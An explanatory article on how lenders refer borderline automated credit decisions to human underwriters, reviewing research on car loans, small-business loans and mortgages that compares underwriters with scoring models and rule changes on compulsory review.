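# Human review of borderline credit applications: how lenders refer automated decisions to underwriters, and what it does to lending quality

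## How an automated lending decision reaches approve, decline or refer

Human review of borderline credit applications splits lending decisions between software and staff. The software approves the applications that look safest, declines those that look riskiest, and refers the ones in between to an underwriter, who decides them by hand. Edelman, in *Credit Scoring as a Strategic Management Tool*, dates credit scoring in roughly its present form, with fast calculation and automatic decisions on at least some cases, to the 1970s in the United States and the 1980s in Britain.

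Lenders keep underwriters because a person can sometimes learn things the software has no record of. But underwriters must be paid, their reviews delay decisions, and they can make worse decisions than the software would have. Whether referral improves lending depends a good deal on how the process works, so it helps to follow one application through it.

### From the dealer to the score

Dealers arrange about 90 per cent of US car loans, according to *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025), a study of automated underwriting at car lenders. After the buyer settles on a vehicle and a price, the dealership's finance agent sends the application to one or more lenders. The application includes the buyer's address, monthly income, rent or mortgage payment and Social Security number, as well as details of the vehicle and the proposed loan terms. Among the new-car loans from 2018 to 2022 that Khoei studied,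 the average borrower borrowed $31,281 over 68 months, paid $535 a month and had a household income just under $100,000.

Software then processes the application, usually in seconds. The lender Santander Consumer lists the steps in DRIVE (2025), a prospectus for investors in its loans. The system fetches outside data such as the applicant's credit report, computes a risk score, writes key data to a record that staff cannot alter by hand, sets a price to match the risk, and sends the dealer an answer.

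Some checks can stop an application whatever its score. For example, if the Social Security number does not match the address, the application goes to a person, who may contact the dealer to resolve the mismatch. Lenders also have fixed policy rules that every applicant must satisfy, such as a minimum age. Under a stricter rule at Fifth Third Bank, the system automatically rejects applicants whose credit-bureau score puts them below "prime", according to the prospectus for a 2023 sale of car-loan securities.

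A credit score is a number, computed from an applicant's data, that ranks applicants by risk of default. The FDIC, a US bank supervisor, describes the traditional method in *Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 chapter of its manual for examining credit-card lenders. The score's developer assigns points to each answer on the application and each entry in the credit report, and the total is the score. FICO, the best-known American score, runs from 300 to 850 in its classic version, and higher scores indicate lower risk. Car lenders commonly add their own custom score.

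A credit score only ranks applicants by risk. Converting it into a default probability, the model's estimate from 0 to 1 that an applicant would default if given the loan, requires checking how often earlier borrowers with the same score defaulted. In a hypothetical example from the FDIC, a credit bureau's chart shows 1 bad account in 20 at a certain score, a probability of 0.05, while the bank's own experience at that score is 5 in 20, or 0.25. The score may rank applicants correctly in both cases, but a bank that used the bureau's chart to price its loans would charge too little for the risk.

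Default means failure to repay as agreed, and lenders usually count a loan as defaulted once a payment is 90 days overdue within a set period. Longer periods capture more defaults. In Khoei's sample, 1.2 per cent of loans had defaulted within 12 months of origination, 2.9 per cent within 24 and 4.7 per cent within 36.

### Cut-offs and the three outcomes

A cut-off is a score, or a default probability, at which the automatic outcome changes. With a single score cut-off, the lender approves everyone at or above it and declines everyone below. To refer applications by score, a lender needs two cut-offs. For example, a hypothetical lender might automatically approve applicants who score 700 or more and decline those who score below 640. An underwriter would then decide applications in the review band, from 640 to 699.

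Real systems are more complicated than a single scale of scores. The factors Khoei lists include the loan as a share of the car's value, the monthly payment as a share of income, total debts, and the car's age and mileage. Many combinations of these lead to automatic approval. Some card lenders use two scores with a cut-off on each, and applicants who pass one but fail the other fall into what the FDIC calls a gray area.

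Santander Consumer's automated system has five possible results. "Approved" grants the credit as requested. "Conditioned" means that the score clears the cut-off but the deal or the vehicle does not qualify as it stands, and "Counteroffer" grants a different amount or different terms. "Decline" means that the score fell short, and "Reject" means that the application broke a basic rule such as the minimum age. If the system reaches no automatic decision, a person reviews the application. A dealer who dislikes the result can propose a different deal, sometimes by talking to the lender directly, so people may be involved even after the software has made a decision.

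The underwriter looks at the application, the credit report, the debt ratios and any earlier loans with the same lender. Most of this is hard information, meaning facts recorded in a standard form that a model can use just as well. The underwriter may have an advantage in soft information, which is learned from conversation, context or judgement and is not in the model's data. Khoei's examples include a stated income that looks implausibly high for the occupation, layoffs spreading through the applicant's industry, and an old bankruptcy that still lowers the score of someone whose finances have recovered. Bankruptcies stay on US credit reports for seven to ten years. The underwriter then approves, declines, or approves on conditions such as a co-applicant, a larger down payment or a cheaper car.

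An override is a human decision that differs from the model's recommendation. Approving an applicant the model would decline is a low-side override, and declining one it would approve is a high-side override. Edelman works through a table of 34,060 applications from the summer of 2000, taken from a training course on scoring. The lender declined 3,165 of the 31,574 applicants who scored at or above the cut-off (10 per cent) and accepted 130 of the 2,486 who scored below it (about 5 per cent).

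### What "refer" can mean

Underwriters' work on referred applications differs between lenders. At some, Edelman writes, they deal only with proofs and with mismatches in credit-bureau data, and hardly assess risk. At others, the score only sorts the queue, and underwriters judge the risk of each case themselves. Edelman thinks the most common arrangement is between these, where the lender automates many decisions and underwriters decide a small group of cases close to the score cut-off or to the limit in a policy rule.

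The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures US mortgages, requires lenders to run nearly all applications through a scoring algorithm named TOTAL. *TOTAL Scorecard*, a page from the US housing department (HUD), describes two possible results. "Accept" means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, except in some cases that its handbook requires the lender to downgrade. "Refer" means that an FHA-approved underwriter must underwrite the loan. TOTAL has no automatic decline. According to HUD, the FHA typically approves applications above a score threshold, and applicants below it may seek approval through manual underwriting, so in effect even the lowest-scoring applications can go to an underwriter. Lenders may not accept or deny a loan on the TOTAL result alone.

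Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, has a similar-sounding result called "Refer with Caution". Under *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023), the lender first checks that the software had the right income, assets and debts, looks for errors in the credit report, and resubmits any corrected data for a new recommendation. The lender should also ask whether an unusual event explains serious credit trouble in the past. If the result stands, the lender may underwrite the loan by hand, but only if Fannie Mae buys hand-underwritten loans of that type. Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's counterpart, calls the equivalent result "Caution", and its *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* describes it to lenders as a redirection, not a rejection.

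Referral can also mean that a second person has to approve the loan. Underwriters at Fifth Third can make exceptions to the bank's policies if they have the authority, but a loan with several exceptions needs approval at a higher level. The bank's risk management staff monitor the exceptions, and the bank aims to keep them below 5 per cent of its lending by value. An independent second reviewer of this sort is a risk manager, unlike a loan officer, who also deals with the customer or sells the loan.

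Referral rates are hard to compare between lenders because lenders refer applications for different reasons. One lender may refer a third of its applications so that staff can collect missing payslips, while another refers a third so that staff can reassess the risk. Their referral rates are the same, but there is no reason to expect the same effect on defaults.

### How far US car lenders automate

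Lenders that bundle car loans into publicly traded securities must report data on every loan to the US Securities and Exchange Commission each month. The data include an "underwriting indicator", which Khoei reads as showing whether software or a person underwrote the loan. On that reading, car lenders differed widely in how much they automated between 2018 and 2022. Capital One, CarMax, Ford Credit, Exeter Finance, Hyundai Capital, Mercedes-Benz Financial and World Omni relied almost entirely on automation. Ally, American Honda Finance, BMW Financial Services, GM Financial, Nissan Finance, Santander, Toyota Financial Services and Volkswagen Financial Services mixed the two methods. Within this group, Nissan Finance underwrote more than half of its loans by hand, while GM Financial, also the finance arm of a carmaker, relied far more on software. Only Fifth Third Bank underwrote every loan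 by hand. Each lender's share of automated loans barely changed over the five years, which Khoei takes as a sign of lasting company choices.

The Fifth Third figure is hard to accept because the bank's 2023 prospectus describes an algorithm that sorts every application into "Automated-Approval", "Automated-Decline" or "Recommend-Investigate", and underwriters decide only the cases that the algorithm leaves open. The indicator may be the problem. In the federal disclosure rules for mortgages, as the eCFR prints them, an indicator of the same name records whether a loan met the lender's first level of underwriting criteria. It doesn't show who decided, since a person can approve a loan that meets every criterion. If car lenders use the same definition, some of the gap between them may come from how they fill in the form, so Nissan's share is also in doubt.

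The shares also cover only loans made, not all applications received. A lender could decline most applicants by software, underwrite the rest by hand, and appear in these data as wholly manual.

### Why a low default rate proves little

Lending quality is how good a lender's decisions are as a whole, judged by the profit or loss per application, the defaults, and the good payers wrongly declined. The default rate covers only one of these, and a lender can lower it simply by declining more applicants.

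Edelman uses the table to estimate roughly how many of the applicants whom underwriters declined would have been good or bad accounts. The calculation assumes that the scorecard's forecasts hold for accepted and declined applicants combined, and works backwards from them. An account counts as bad if it fell three or more payments behind by August 2001, about a year after it opened, and as good if it was never more than one payment behind.

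| Credit score | Accepted: good | Accepted: bad | Declined: good (estimated) | Declined: bad (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205–209, just above the cut-off | 378 | 73 | 314 | 183 |
| 250 and above | 15,775 | 676 | 365 | 23 |

In both rows the declines lowered the default rate among accepted accounts, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they were profitable. Suppose that one bad account wipes out the profit on five good ones. Declining applicants just above the cut-off then saved the lender the profit on about 600 good accounts. Among the high scorers, the underwriters turned away 365 good payers to avoid 23 bad ones, which cost the lender the profit on about 250 good accounts.

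### Selective labels

The two estimated columns are the weakest part of that calculation. A lender sees repayment only on the loans it made, so nobody knows whether the declined applicants in those columns would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

Low-side overrides are therefore much easier to judge than high-side ones. Of the 130 applicants accepted below the cut-off, Edelman counts 90 good accounts and 21 bad, with the rest in between. It is only possible to infer how the 3,165 applicants declined above it would have performed. Students on the training course try a range of assumptions about how well the underwriters chose whom to decline, including, at one extreme, that they chose more or less at random. The assessment of the underwriters changes with the assumption.

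The same gap affects the models, since developers build them largely on the records of people who got loans. The FDIC describes the usual remedy, reject inference, in which the developer makes assumptions about how declined applicants would have performed. Lending to these applicants to see how they perform would be more reliable, but the FDIC considers it too expensive to do just to improve a model.

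It is also hard to compare underwriters with software, because underwriters get the difficult cases. If the loans they approve default more often than the automatic approvals, the difference may be due entirely to the applications they received.

### Three ways to make a fair comparison

Random assignment deals with this most directly. The lender randomly assigns each application to an underwriter or to the model, so that the two groups of applicants differ only by chance, and then compares profit per application between the groups. A declined applicant brings in no loan profit, so the lender doesn't have to guess how that person would have repaid, though it still can't tell how many good payers were wrongly declined. Khoei describes one such experiment in US car lending, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2024).

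Where nobody has run an experiment, a lender's own rules may allow a similar comparison. At Nissan Finance, the share of loans recorded as automated jumps by 16 percentage points at a credit score of 720. At Volkswagen Financial Services, it jumps by 20 points at 660 and by 24 at 700. A Nissan borrower with a score of 719 is about as risky as one with 721, but an underwriter is more likely to have reviewed the application. Comparing borrowers just either side of such a threshold is called a regression discontinuity design. The researcher divides the difference in default rates across the threshold by the difference in the share of loans automated. If the default rate were 0.4 percentage points higher just above a threshold where automation rose by 16 points, the estimated effect of automating a loan would be 0.4 ÷ 0.16, or 2.5 percentage points. This estimate applies only to borrowers near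 the threshold. If the data cover only completed loans, it also excludes applicants the lender declined on either side.

Other studies use a change that affects only some lenders or loans. Researchers measure the rise or fall in defaults in the affected group and subtract the rise or fall in the unaffected group over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. If defaults rose from 3 to 5 per cent where a lender dropped human review, and from 3 to 4 per cent where review continued, the estimated effect is 1 percentage point. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, but it assumes that defaults in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Researchers usually check whether they did so before the change. Khoei combined this method with the thresholds at Nissan and Volkswagen, and found that automated loans did worse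 relative to hand-underwritten ones once the pandemic began.

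## Human underwriters and models compared on similar applications

A lender pays for every review, so it first needs to know whether an underwriter adds anything to the model. Gates, Perry and Zorn compared manual and automated underwriting of mortgages at Freddie Mac in 2002. The best evidence now comes from the random-assignment experiment on car loans that Khoei describes. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams published it in *Management Science* as *Rise of the Machines* (2025).

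### A randomised experiment in subprime car lending

The lender buys loans from more than 4,000 US car dealerships. Its customers are subprime borrowers, who have weak credit records and pay about 19 per cent interest on average. At the end of 2012 it launched a system that could decide applications without staff, but it also kept its underwriters. It then randomly assigned each application to the model or to an underwriter, with an equal chance of each. In a 2021 presentation of the study, Jansen and colleagues report about 2 million applications, which led to about 140,000 loans. Neither borrowers nor dealers knew about the experiment.

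Besides approving or declining applications, both the underwriters and the model usually had to bid for each loan against three to ten other lenders, according to *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft of the paper. A bid included an interest rate and the discount at which the lender would buy the loan. Underwriters set rates from written guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, with one rate per tier. The model put the borrower's risk factors into an equation with weights from a regression, a simple method compared with those lenders can use now.

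Jansen and colleagues measure profit as the present value of what the lender collects on a loan, minus what it paid for the loan, divided by what it paid. The underwriters' loans earned 26.4 per cent. The model's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative gain of 10.2 per cent. The difference is roughly $480 on an average loan of about $17,800, not counting any saving on underwriters' wages.

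About 23.5 per cent of the underwriters' loans had defaulted by July 2019, when the data end. The default rate on the model's loans was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative difference of 6.8 per cent. This is notable because the model's loans also carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, and higher rates usually go with riskier borrowers.

Jansen and colleagues had to project the remaining payments on the many loans that were still running when the data ended. The appendix to their published paper shows that the model still did better than the underwriters on the about 18,900 loans whose full term fell within the data. Its profit was 2.5 points higher and its default rate 1.7 points lower. When the researchers compared loans with similar credit scores, debts, terms, cars and dealers, the profit gap narrowed only to 2.4 points and the default gap widened to 2.1. One possible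 reason the underwriters did worse is that dealers, who want the sale to go through, sometimes gave them extra information in support of a borrower.

The main weakness is that the data cover only loans made. Sasha Indarte, a finance professor at Wharton who discussed the paper at a conference, wanted to see the characteristics of rejected applicants, to confirm that the two groups started out alike, and more detail on how the firm randomised (Indarte, 2021). Without the rejected applications, nobody can calculate profit per application directly. The model and the underwriters produced roughly equal numbers of loans of similar size, so the model probably earned more per application too. But the equal numbers are weaker evidence for this because the lender sent more applications to the model towards the end, as its managers grew confident in the system.

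### Risky loans and complex loans

The model's advantage depended heavily on the borrower. Jansen and colleagues split borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio, and calculated how much more profit the model's loans earned in each of the nine groups, in percentage points:

| Credit score | High debt-to-income | Medium | Low debt-to-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.31 | 3.98 | 2.39 |
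| Medium | 3.52 | 2.92 | 1.77 |
| High | 2.44 | 2.45 | 2.64 |

*Rise of the Machines* reports a gap between human and machine performance that is about half as large for the safest borrowers as for the riskiest. The gap is still 2.64 points among the safest, who have high scores and low debts, so the table does not fully support the abstract's description of performance as similar for low-risk, less complex loans. These are also the safest borrowers of a subprime lender, and many would look risky to a bank.

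Complexity is different from risk. To measure it, the researchers trained a default model on the lender's loans from 1997 to 2012, recorded the size of each prediction error, and identified the characteristics associated with large errors. These were low credit scores, large loans, high loan-to-value ratios and older cars. A new loan counts as complex if its characteristics predict a large error.

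Complexity and risk overlap for a mathematical reason. Suppose a model correctly gives an applicant a default probability of *p*. Its error is 1 − *p* if the applicant defaults, which happens with probability *p*, and *p* otherwise, so its average error is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This rises from 0.095 when *p* is 0.05 to 0.375 when *p* is 0.25 and 0.5 when *p* is 0.5. At a lender where about a quarter of loans default, riskier loans will therefore mostly also be harder to predict.

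In their 2021 presentation, Jansen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of complexity and predicted likelihood of default by including both in one regression. The model's advantage grew with complexity, but it didn't grow detectably with the likelihood of default once complexity was accounted for. So underwriters seem to have had trouble with complex cases, whether or not the risk of default was especially high.

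The authors attribute this partly to people's limited ability to analyse complex problems, which fits how the two methods worked. For a borrower with a good score, modest debts and a newish car, a table of tiers and an equation should give much the same answer. When the factors conflict, the tiers discard detail that the equation keeps, and the underwriter has to weigh the rest by judgement. Underwriters' interest rates also differed more than the model's from the rates that a loan's characteristics would predict. That could mean underwriters were inconsistent, though acting on soft information would produce the same pattern.

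### Bunching at a loan-to-value ratio of 125 per cent

The underwriters' pay may be another explanation. They earned about $41 per contract on average, according to Indarte, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. A low interest rate helped an underwriter win the auction, and therefore the commission, even when the rate was too low for the risk.

The clearest evidence comes from a rule about loan-to-value ratios. If a high-risk borrower's loan exceeded 125 per cent of the car's value, or $12,500 on a $10,000 car, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate. Just below that threshold, an underwriter could offer a risky borrower a competitive rate and stay within the rules. Underwriters' loans clustered just below the threshold far more than the model's did, and the underwriters' borrowers there had lower credit scores, heavier debts and more past bankruptcies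 than the model's.

The researchers compared loans between 124.5 and 125 per cent with other loans between 122.5 and 127.5 per cent. After three years, underwriters' loans just below the 125 per cent line had defaulted 6.5 percentage points more often than their other loans in the range. The model's loans showed no such rise. In the rest of the range, the model's default rate was 1.2 points below the underwriters', which could be chance. Just below the line, the gap was 8.0 points wider. This extra gap was only 0.4 points after 12 months and 4.3 after 24, so a lender that judged its underwriters on first-year defaults would have missed it.

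Underwriters also charged less for these loans. Their rates were about 0.17 points below the model's on comparable loans between 125 and 126 per cent, and about 0.44 points below between 124 and 125 per cent. In the 2021 figures, the model's loans just under the line earned 7.5 points more profit than the underwriters', a relative gain of 27.9 per cent. Jansen and colleagues found no sign that inflated car valuations had brought loans under the line.

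The bunching explains only a small part of the result, because the model still earned 2.3 points more in the rest of the range. But the wish to win auctions could have lowered rates anywhere in the range. Indarte asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate, in which case the complexity result would be further evidence of bad incentives. One test would be whether bunching is stronger among complex loans. Another would be whether underwriters beat the model at maximising their own pay, which would suggest that they are skilled but have bad incentives.

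Indarte also considers caution as an explanation, since a cautious underwriter might accept lower returns for safer loans. The higher default rate on the underwriters' loans makes that unlikely.

### Hard and soft information at a small-business lender

The car experiment can't show how much the underwriters' soft information was worth. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, tries to measure this at a Chinese lender that made unsecured loans to small businesses from 2011 to 2015. The average loan was about 55,000 yuan ($8,000). All borrowers paid much the same interest rate, 24 to 25 per cent a year, so loan officers decided only whom to approve and how much to lend.

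The lender's system assigned borrowers to officers at random. Each officer saw 70 items of hard information, such as credit history, cash flow and unpaid bills. Officers could also look at photographs of the business and telephone the borrower, relatives or co-workers, which they did in about half of cases. The lender had no algorithm for rating borrowers.

Liu trained a separate model to imitate each officer, predicting from the hard information alone how much that officer would lend. Liu treats the difference between the actual and predicted amounts as soft information. If an officer lent 70,000 yuan when the model predicted 55,000, the extra 15,000 could reflect something the officer learned from a call or a photograph, or it could reflect the officer's mood. These differences predicted which loans turned out profitable, so at least some of them reflected real knowledge.

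Liu then trained models to predict repayment, and simulated what would have happened if the lender had given its largest loans to the borrowers with the best predictions. The simulation kept the same set of loan sizes each month and never exceeded what a borrower had asked for. Liu's 2020 draft gives the profit, as a share of the amount lent, on 6,776 loans held back from the training:

| Who or what set the loan sizes | Profit rate |
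|---|---|
| Linear model | 13.5% |
| Officers, hard information only (simulated) | 14.0% |
| Officers, actual decisions | 15.6% |
| Boosted decision trees | 21.5% |

Soft information added 1.6 points, the difference between the officers' actual decisions and their simulated decisions without it. Liu considers this a minimum because some of what officers learned from calls also shows up in the hard information. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can pick up interactions between facts, earned 7.5 points more than the officers' simulated decisions using the same hard information. The linear model did worse than the officers, but in the car experiment an ordinary regression equation beat the underwriters. Whether a model outperforms people therefore depends on both the model and the people.

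Counting each category as a separate variable, the hard information contained 205 variables. The officers used between 25 and 56 of them, and the boosted trees used 147. Officers also overreacted to striking bad news, such as a very large drop in cash flow, and cut loan sizes too far. Experience did not reduce this overreaction and may have increased it. But the same striking figures also led officers to examine applications more closely. They spent 77 minutes on these applications, compared with 68 on others, and their soft information predicted profit slightly better.

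Liu's officers had less incentive than the car underwriters to lend badly. They didn't look for customers or set prices, and they often lent too little to good borrowers, which chasing volume doesn't easily explain. However, the model's loan sizes were tested only in a simulation, and only on borrowers the officers had approved. The simulation therefore tests how much to lend but provides little evidence about whom to decline.

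### From replacing underwriters to referring cases

Both studies compare a person with a model across the lender's whole range of business. Neither tests an underwriter who reviews only borderline applications and can see the model's output. An underwriter who does worse than the model overall could still improve decisions on those applications.

Suppose 100 borderline applicants look identical to the model, and 20 of them would default. If each default wipes out the profit on five good loans, approving everyone would earn the profit on 80 loans but lose the profit on 100, so the model declines them all. Now suppose an underwriter uses telephone calls to sort the applicants into two groups of 50, one with 5 future defaulters and the other with 15. Approving only the first group earns the profit on 45 good loans and loses the profit on 25, so the lender gains the profit on 20 good loans, less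 the cost of 100 reviews. If the underwriter learned nothing from the calls and approved 50 applicants at random, the lender would on average lose the profit on 10 good loans, plus the cost of the reviews.

The car experiment makes it harder to assume that underwriters will be in the first position, because lenders often refer cases that are hard to judge, and the underwriters fell furthest behind on those. Liu's evidence is more favourable to review, since the officers' judgments did add something. Liu also writes that officers told borrowers in the middle of the range apart about as well as the boosted trees did, and had severe trouble only at the extremes. That would strongly support referral, but Liu's figures don't fully bear it out. Actual profit rose from 13 to 25 per cent between the third and eighth tenths of the trees' ranking, but stayed at 14 per cent between the same points in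 the officers' ranking.

Underwriters' incentives may matter as much as their ability. A lender could refer applications to underwriters who don't set interest rates or earn commission, and who would therefore have no reason to bunch loans under a cutoff. The experiment can't show how well such underwriters would do.

The results from Jansen and colleagues may not apply to safer borrowers or worse economic conditions. Near the credit-score thresholds at Nissan and Volkswagen, Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between automated and hand-underwritten loans before the pandemic. Those thresholds are at fairly high scores, where Jansen and colleagues also found smaller gaps. Their data end before the pandemic. Berg's study of a threshold at which human review became compulsory comes closer to testing referral.

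## What happened when compulsory human review was added or removed

Two rule changes come close to testing referral itself. In 2009 a European bank began requiring a second person to approve some of its riskier mortgages, and defaults on them fell by more than half. In 2016 the FHA stopped requiring manual underwriting for some of its riskiest applicants. Lenders then made many more loans to these applicants, with no detectable rise in missed payments among comparable loans. The first result seems to favour human review and the second seems to count against it, though the reviews differed in important ways.

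### A traffic-light rule at a European bank

Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied about 75,000 mortgage applications the bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. All were for homes the applicants would live in, and the bank kept the loans on its own books.

In a working paper from January 2014, Berg describes how the bank decided applications. A loan officer entered the applicant's income, living costs and debts, the value of the home and the loan requested. The bank's software used these to compute a loan-to-value ratio and a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst), and gave the application a colour. The loan officer could approve a "green" application alone, but a "yellow" one also needed a risk manager's approval. The bank rejected "red" applications, those with a rating of 9 or worse, without review. These were less than 1 per cent of the total.

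Until April 2009 an application was yellow only if the loan exceeded 100 per cent of the home's value, which was possible because the bank also financed taxes and brokers' fees. In May 2009 the bank widened the yellow zone to include ratings 6 to 8 where the loan was between 90 and 100 per cent of the home's value, and rating 8 where it was between 72 and 90 per cent. Over the whole period, 11 per cent of applications were yellow.

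The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They read the documents on screen, questioned the loan officer by telephone or email, and usually decided within a day or two. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent, but it paid risk managers a fixed salary and held them responsible for keeping defaults down. An implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications was meant to stop them from rejecting too many. They accepted about 80 per cent.

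Berg gives examples of their decisions. In one case the risk manager rejected an application because it counted the rent from the applicant's other flat twice. In another, the risk manager rejected a couple aged 45 who wanted to buy an old house but had no savings to put in and had not budgeted for the repairs it needed. Another couple, aged 30, applied for €500,000 with no savings and only fixed-term jobs. The risk manager asked for a CV, saw top grades from leading universities and internships at well-known firms, and approved the loan.

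### How much defaults fell

Berg counts a loan as in default if, within 24 months, it was 90 days overdue or the borrower was unlikely to pay. Yellow loans defaulted slightly more often than green ones, at 3.18 per cent against 2.81, but they were riskier to begin with. The change of rule allows a fairer comparison. These are the default rates on loans of between 90 and 100 per cent of the home's value:

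| Rating | February 2008 – April 2009 | May 2009 – September 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 5.26% | 3.42% |
| 5 | 9.36% | 4.36% |
| 6 | 14.15% | 2.54% (risk manager required) |
| 7 | 17.44% | 3.46% (risk manager required) |
| 8 | 15.97% | 4.84% (risk manager required) |

Default rates fell in every row as the economy improved, so the estimate has to exclude the economy's effect. At rating 5, where loan officers still decided alone, the later default rate was 0.47 times the earlier one. At rating 6 it was 0.18 times the earlier one, which is about 61 per cent lower than if it had followed the trend at rating 5.

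Berg does this difference-in-differences calculation in proportions instead of percentage points because a better economy will probably remove more points from a 10 per cent default rate than from a 1 per cent one. Across all the loans, the bank's new rule cut the odds of default by 59 to 61 per cent, depending on which loan and borrower characteristics Berg adjusted for. When defaults are rare, their probability falls by nearly the same proportion as the odds. The affected and unaffected loans had followed similar trends before May 2009, when the drop came suddenly.

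Before May 2009, borrowers with a rating of 6 defaulted more often than those with a 5, as expected. Afterwards they defaulted less often than those with a 5, although the model still rated them riskier. Berg uses a regression discontinuity comparison of 4,013 loans near the cutoff between the two ratings and estimates that the risk managers' involvement lowered the default rate by 3.3 percentage points.

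Loan officers could distort this comparison by changing an applicant's figures until a doubtful application turned green. The bank's system kept the first figures each officer entered, so Berg used the colour those figures would have produced to predict whether the application needed a risk manager. The estimated effect shrank only to 2.9 points, but it was less precise and statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

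The effect was about the same for loan officers who had handled many applications, so inexperience does not explain the result. The effect was also no larger for the bank's existing customers, whose risks an officer might have wanted to overlook.

### Halving defaults while approving four in five

Rejecting a fifth of applications could halve the default rate if the rejected applicants were much more likely to default than the others. Suppose that 5 of 100 applicants would default. If the risk managers approve 80 and 2.5 per cent of these default, that is 2 defaults, so 3 of the 20 rejected applicants would have defaulted. This is a rate of 15 per cent, the figure Berg gives. A formula in the same working paper, based on the lower share of yellow applications that ended in a loan, implies 10 per cent.

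Berg spreads the 15 per cent default rate over two years and compares the resulting 7.5 per cent a year with the bank's margin of about 1 per cent. But the bank expected to recover about 69 per cent of a defaulted loan on yellow applications, so the annual loss would have been about 2.3 per cent of the amount lent, or 1.5 per cent on the lower figure. Both are above the margin, so the rejections probably saved the bank money, even though 17 of the 20 rejected applicants in the example would not have defaulted within two years.

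The calculation assumes that the whole improvement came from rejections, but a loan officer who expects awkward questions might hold back a weak application or ask the customer for a larger deposit. In slides from May 2014, Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else, but his presence discouraged poor candidates, so the Church rarely rejected one. If risk managers worked partly in this way, the 15 per cent figure overstates the risk of the applicants they rejected.

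The bank also widened review during a downturn. In conference slides discussing the paper, *Session on "Risk Management"*, DeYoung (2014) asks why the bank had not done so in the preceding expansion and suggests that the extra review might not be worthwhile in good times. Berg's data can't show whether this is right, or how the policy affected the bank's earnings and growth.

### The FHA stops requiring manual underwriting

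In April 2013, the FHA began requiring human review of applicants with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43 per cent of income. Its TOTAL algorithm had to return "Refer" for these applicants. An underwriter then gathered more documents, heard the borrower's explanations and decided whether to approve the loan, which could take several weeks. The FHA removed the rule in August 2016, and TOTAL could again accept these applicants directly.

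Gao, Yi and Zhang studied the removal in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (2024), using FHA-insured loans for house purchases from August 2015 to August 2017. The 2013 rule had made little difference at first, because lenders already made few loans to people with such low scores. The algorithm, which dates from 2012, did not change during the study period. It may be a logistic regression, a simple statistical model by current standards.

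Before the change, 8 to 9 per cent of loans to borrowers with scores below 620 had debt ratios above 43 per cent. This share rose to 23 per cent within two months and nearly 37 per cent after five. There was no such jump among borrowers with higher scores, whom the rule had never covered.

Some of the increase came from people who would have borrowed anyway. Under the old rule, loans clustered just below a debt ratio of 43 per cent, as borrowers took smaller loans or found extra income to declare. To separate these borrowers from new ones, the researchers estimated how low-score loans would have been spread across debt ratios if the rule had stayed. They took the spread in the year before the change and added the shift among high-score borrowers over the same period. Because the high-score market is much larger, they scaled both groups by the number of loans with debt ratios up to 35 per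 cent, a range in which the new policy had no visible effect.

Relative to this estimate, the number of loans to low-score borrowers rose by 10.3 per cent. Loans with debt ratios between 35 and 43 per cent fell by the equivalent of 8.6 per cent of all low-score lending, which suggests that many borrowers moved above the old threshold. The same calculation for August 2015, when no referral rule changed, showed no comparable shift.

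Lenders seem to have decided applications differently, not just processed them faster. Denial rates fell for the affected applicants even within the same lender, although the researchers had to estimate applicants' scores and debt ratios from other data. Lending grew by about 5 per cent in markets where applications were rising fastest and 12 per cent elsewhere, which suggests that the main benefit was not relief for overworked underwriters. After the change, 81 per cent of loans to the affected applicants came from lenders that already made such loans.

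### Delinquency among comparable loans

Gao and colleagues count a loan as delinquent if it fell 90 days behind within two years. The rate was about 6 per cent across their sample and 14 per cent for borrowers with low scores and high debt ratios. They compared the change in delinquency among low-score borrowers with the change among high-score borrowers, separately for debt ratios above and below 43 per cent. They found no significant increase for low-score borrowers relative to high-score borrowers in either range, and most of the estimates were slightly negative. The result was the same over three, four and five years, and in the counties where unemployment rose most.

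If manual underwriting had been halving delinquency, as the risk managers in Berg's study halved defaults, removing it should have roughly doubled the rate, which would have been hard to miss. A smaller effect is harder to rule out because the mix of borrowers may also have changed. People who had previously kept their debts just below 43 per cent may have been more careful with money than their scores suggested. If some of them then moved above 43 per cent, they could have offset some of the increase in delinquency caused by weaker screening. The researchers can't adjust for this carefulness, though they do adjust for income and loan size.

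Wallace (2024), a finance professor at Berkeley, raises other doubts in slides that discuss an earlier version of the paper and share its title. The data lack some loan terms, such as borrowers' upfront fees, and outsiders know little about how TOTAL works or how often it is wrong. Lenders were also adjusting to other new rules on debt ratios. Wallace still considers the measurement credible.

Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, found a similar result after a similar change elsewhere in the mortgage market. When restrictions on scoring certain applicants were lifted in a major automated underwriting system, more of those applicants got loans, with no noticeable rise in credit risk.

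### Why average delinquency still rose

The average delinquency rate rises when lenders make more of the risky types of loan, even if each type is as safe as before. Suppose a lender has 1,000 loans with a delinquency rate of 6 per cent, or 60 delinquent loans. If it makes 11 more loans to borrowers with low scores and high debt ratios, of whom 14 per cent fall behind, that adds about 1.5 delinquent loans. The average rises to nearly 6.1 per cent, a relative increase of about 1.5 per cent.

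Gao and colleagues roughly estimate that, across the FHA as a whole, the new policy increased lending by 1.10 per cent in value and the average delinquency rate by 1.61 per cent. The delinquency figure is a relative increase, equal to about 0.1 percentage points on a base of 6 per cent. To cover the extra risk, the FHA would have to raise its annual insurance premium by 0.0182 per cent of the loan, or about $36 a year on a loan of $200,000. If it charged everyone the same, safer borrowers would pay part of the cost of lending to riskier ones.

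### The partial return to manual referral in 2019

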